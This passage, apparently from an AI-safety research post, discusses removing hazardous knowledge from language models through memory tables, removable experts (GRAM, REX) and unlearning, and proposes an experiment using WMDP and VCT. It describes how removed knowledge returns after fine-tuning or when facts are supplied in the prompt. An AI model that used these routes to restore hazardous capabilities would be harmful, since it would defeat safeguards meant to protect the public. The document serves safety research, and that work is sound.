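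No memory table or database could have held this attack beforehand, so no developer could have deleted it. A table might have held some of the ingredients, such as the earlier theorem about symmetries. But the model's agents had access to published research and began with an extensive literature review, so they could have found the theorem even if a developer had deleted it from the table. Deleting it would also have removed mathematics that cryptographers need to design secure schemes.

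Results on memory tables suggest that clearing one would do little to a model's skill at finding security weaknesses. Zeroing the table in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash barely changed its score on school mathematics. A table may even improve this skill, since adding Engram improved reasoning more than trivia. But school mathematics is very different from breaking a signature scheme, and nobody has measured how adding or clearing a table affects hacking.

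Some apparent skills may be recall. Ouyang argues in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* that general models predict protein shapes this way. Much everyday hacking also uses published flaws in named versions of software, which a table could plausibly hold. Deleting them from the table would achieve little, since defenders keep public lists of these flaws so that people can install the fixes.

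### Whether a model can work out what is missing

The same problem came up in online discussion of Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues' blog post about GRAM, which trains removable modules for hazardous subjects. The question was whether GRAM remains useful once models can keep learning and work out any missing knowledge for themselves.

The reply is that it does, and that the same question applies to data filtering. Suppose a user gives an advanced model a large amount of virology text, and the model works out dangerous instructions from it. A developer that hosts the model can monitor the text and step in before the model provides the instructions. The user also has to pay for the model to read perhaps millions of tokens that an unrestricted model would not need. On this argument, removal is worthwhile because it makes misuse slower, more expensive and easier to notice.

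The monitoring argument works only for hosted models, because nobody can watch what people do with downloaded weights. The cost argument depends on how much knowledge is missing. A user may need millions of tokens to replace a whole education in virology, but only a single page in the prompt to replace one deleted fact.

Models can recover removed knowledge by reasoning more easily in some subjects than in others. A mathematical weakness in a cipher follows from its published design, so a capable model can find it with enough computation, as Mythos did. How a particular virus behaves is an experimental result, and a model that has lost it may be able to guess from related viruses, but otherwise someone has to look it up or do the experiment. Removal should therefore last longer in biology and chemistry than in cybersecurity.

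### Useful knowledge in the same place

Biology poses a different difficulty because making vaccines requires much of the same knowledge as making biological weapons, as Roland and colleagues point out. Defending and attacking computer systems overlap in the same way. If a developer clears only the rows for a list of dangerous names, the shared knowledge remains, but if the developer clears that too, vaccine researchers can no longer get it from the model.

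The VCT shows how far the overlap extends. Its questions contain nothing explicitly hazardous, so a list of hazardous phrases might not include any phrase from the test, and a model could lose every fact on the list and keep its VCT score. Biosecurity researchers still use the test because someone who could solve its problems would be better able to make a dangerous virus.

If the same skill has both useful and dangerous uses, better localization doesn't help, because there is no separate dangerous part to find. The developer can only decide who gets the skill, and a public model without it would also be worse at ordinary virology.

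### Hazard tests on models with memory tables

No published study appears to have run a hazard benchmark on a model after suppressing, editing or filtering its memory table. The suppression test by Cheng and colleagues and the edits in *EngramEdit* covered only everyday facts and general abilities.

The closest test used removable experts instead of a table. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, introduced a method called REX that, unlike GRAM, works on finished models. It moves hazardous knowledge in four steps:

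1. Find the experts that the model uses more for hazardous text than for general text, copy them as new experts, and weaken the originals.
2. Train on both kinds of text. Hazardous text changes only the new experts, and general text changes only the original ones, with the new ones switched off. Both kinds of text also train the router, which chooses the experts for each token.
3. Cut out the new experts.
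4. Apply a light version of the unlearning method RMU to what is left, because some hazardous knowledge stays in the original experts and in shared parts such as attention.

In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, removing the experts lowered the WMDP biology score by 48.4 points and changed the general MMLU score by less than 3 points. Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned on 250 million tokens of ordinary text. This raised the score of a model treated with RMU alone from 44.1% to 78.3%, near the original model's 83.2%. With REX, the score rose from 32.4% to 42.8%.

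In REX's pipeline, the removable experts are attached during the later fine-tuning and the developer removes them at the end, so they can absorb hazardous knowledge that would otherwise return to the rest of the model. Someone who downloads the public version and retrains it would not have the experts to absorb that knowledge. Jin and colleagues also tested experts, which process the whole running state, so their scores don't show what a table of rows for short phrases can hold.

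Researchers could test this directly by comparing four versions of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash: the intact model, one with the whole table zeroed, one without the rows for a list of hazardous names and phrases, and one without the same number of rows for harmless scientific phrases. They would run each version on WMDP, the text-only part of the VCT, and a test that involves finding planted flaws in newly written code, along with ordinary biology, chemistry and programming questions in the same formats.

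Because the tests differ in how often a guess succeeds, the researcher should compare the share of above-chance performance that each version keeps:

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{s_{\text{cleared}} - g}{s_{\text{intact}} - g}$$

Here $s$ is a score and $g$ is the score expected from guessing. If clearing rows lowered a WMDP score from 75% to 60%, the share kept would be (60 − 25)/(75 − 25), or 70%. The ordinary questions would show how much of the loss was general damage. VCT has only 107 text questions, so a score of 40% has a standard error of almost five points, and the experiment could miss a small effect.

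The researcher would then repeat the tests with passages in the prompt that supply the relevant facts. If the VCT score falls after the rows are cleared but recovers with the passages, the model has lost facts but kept the skill of using them. If the score stays low even with the passages, clearing the rows has damaged the skill as well. If the score never falls, the model's troubleshooting ability does not depend on those rows, however much its WMDP score drops.
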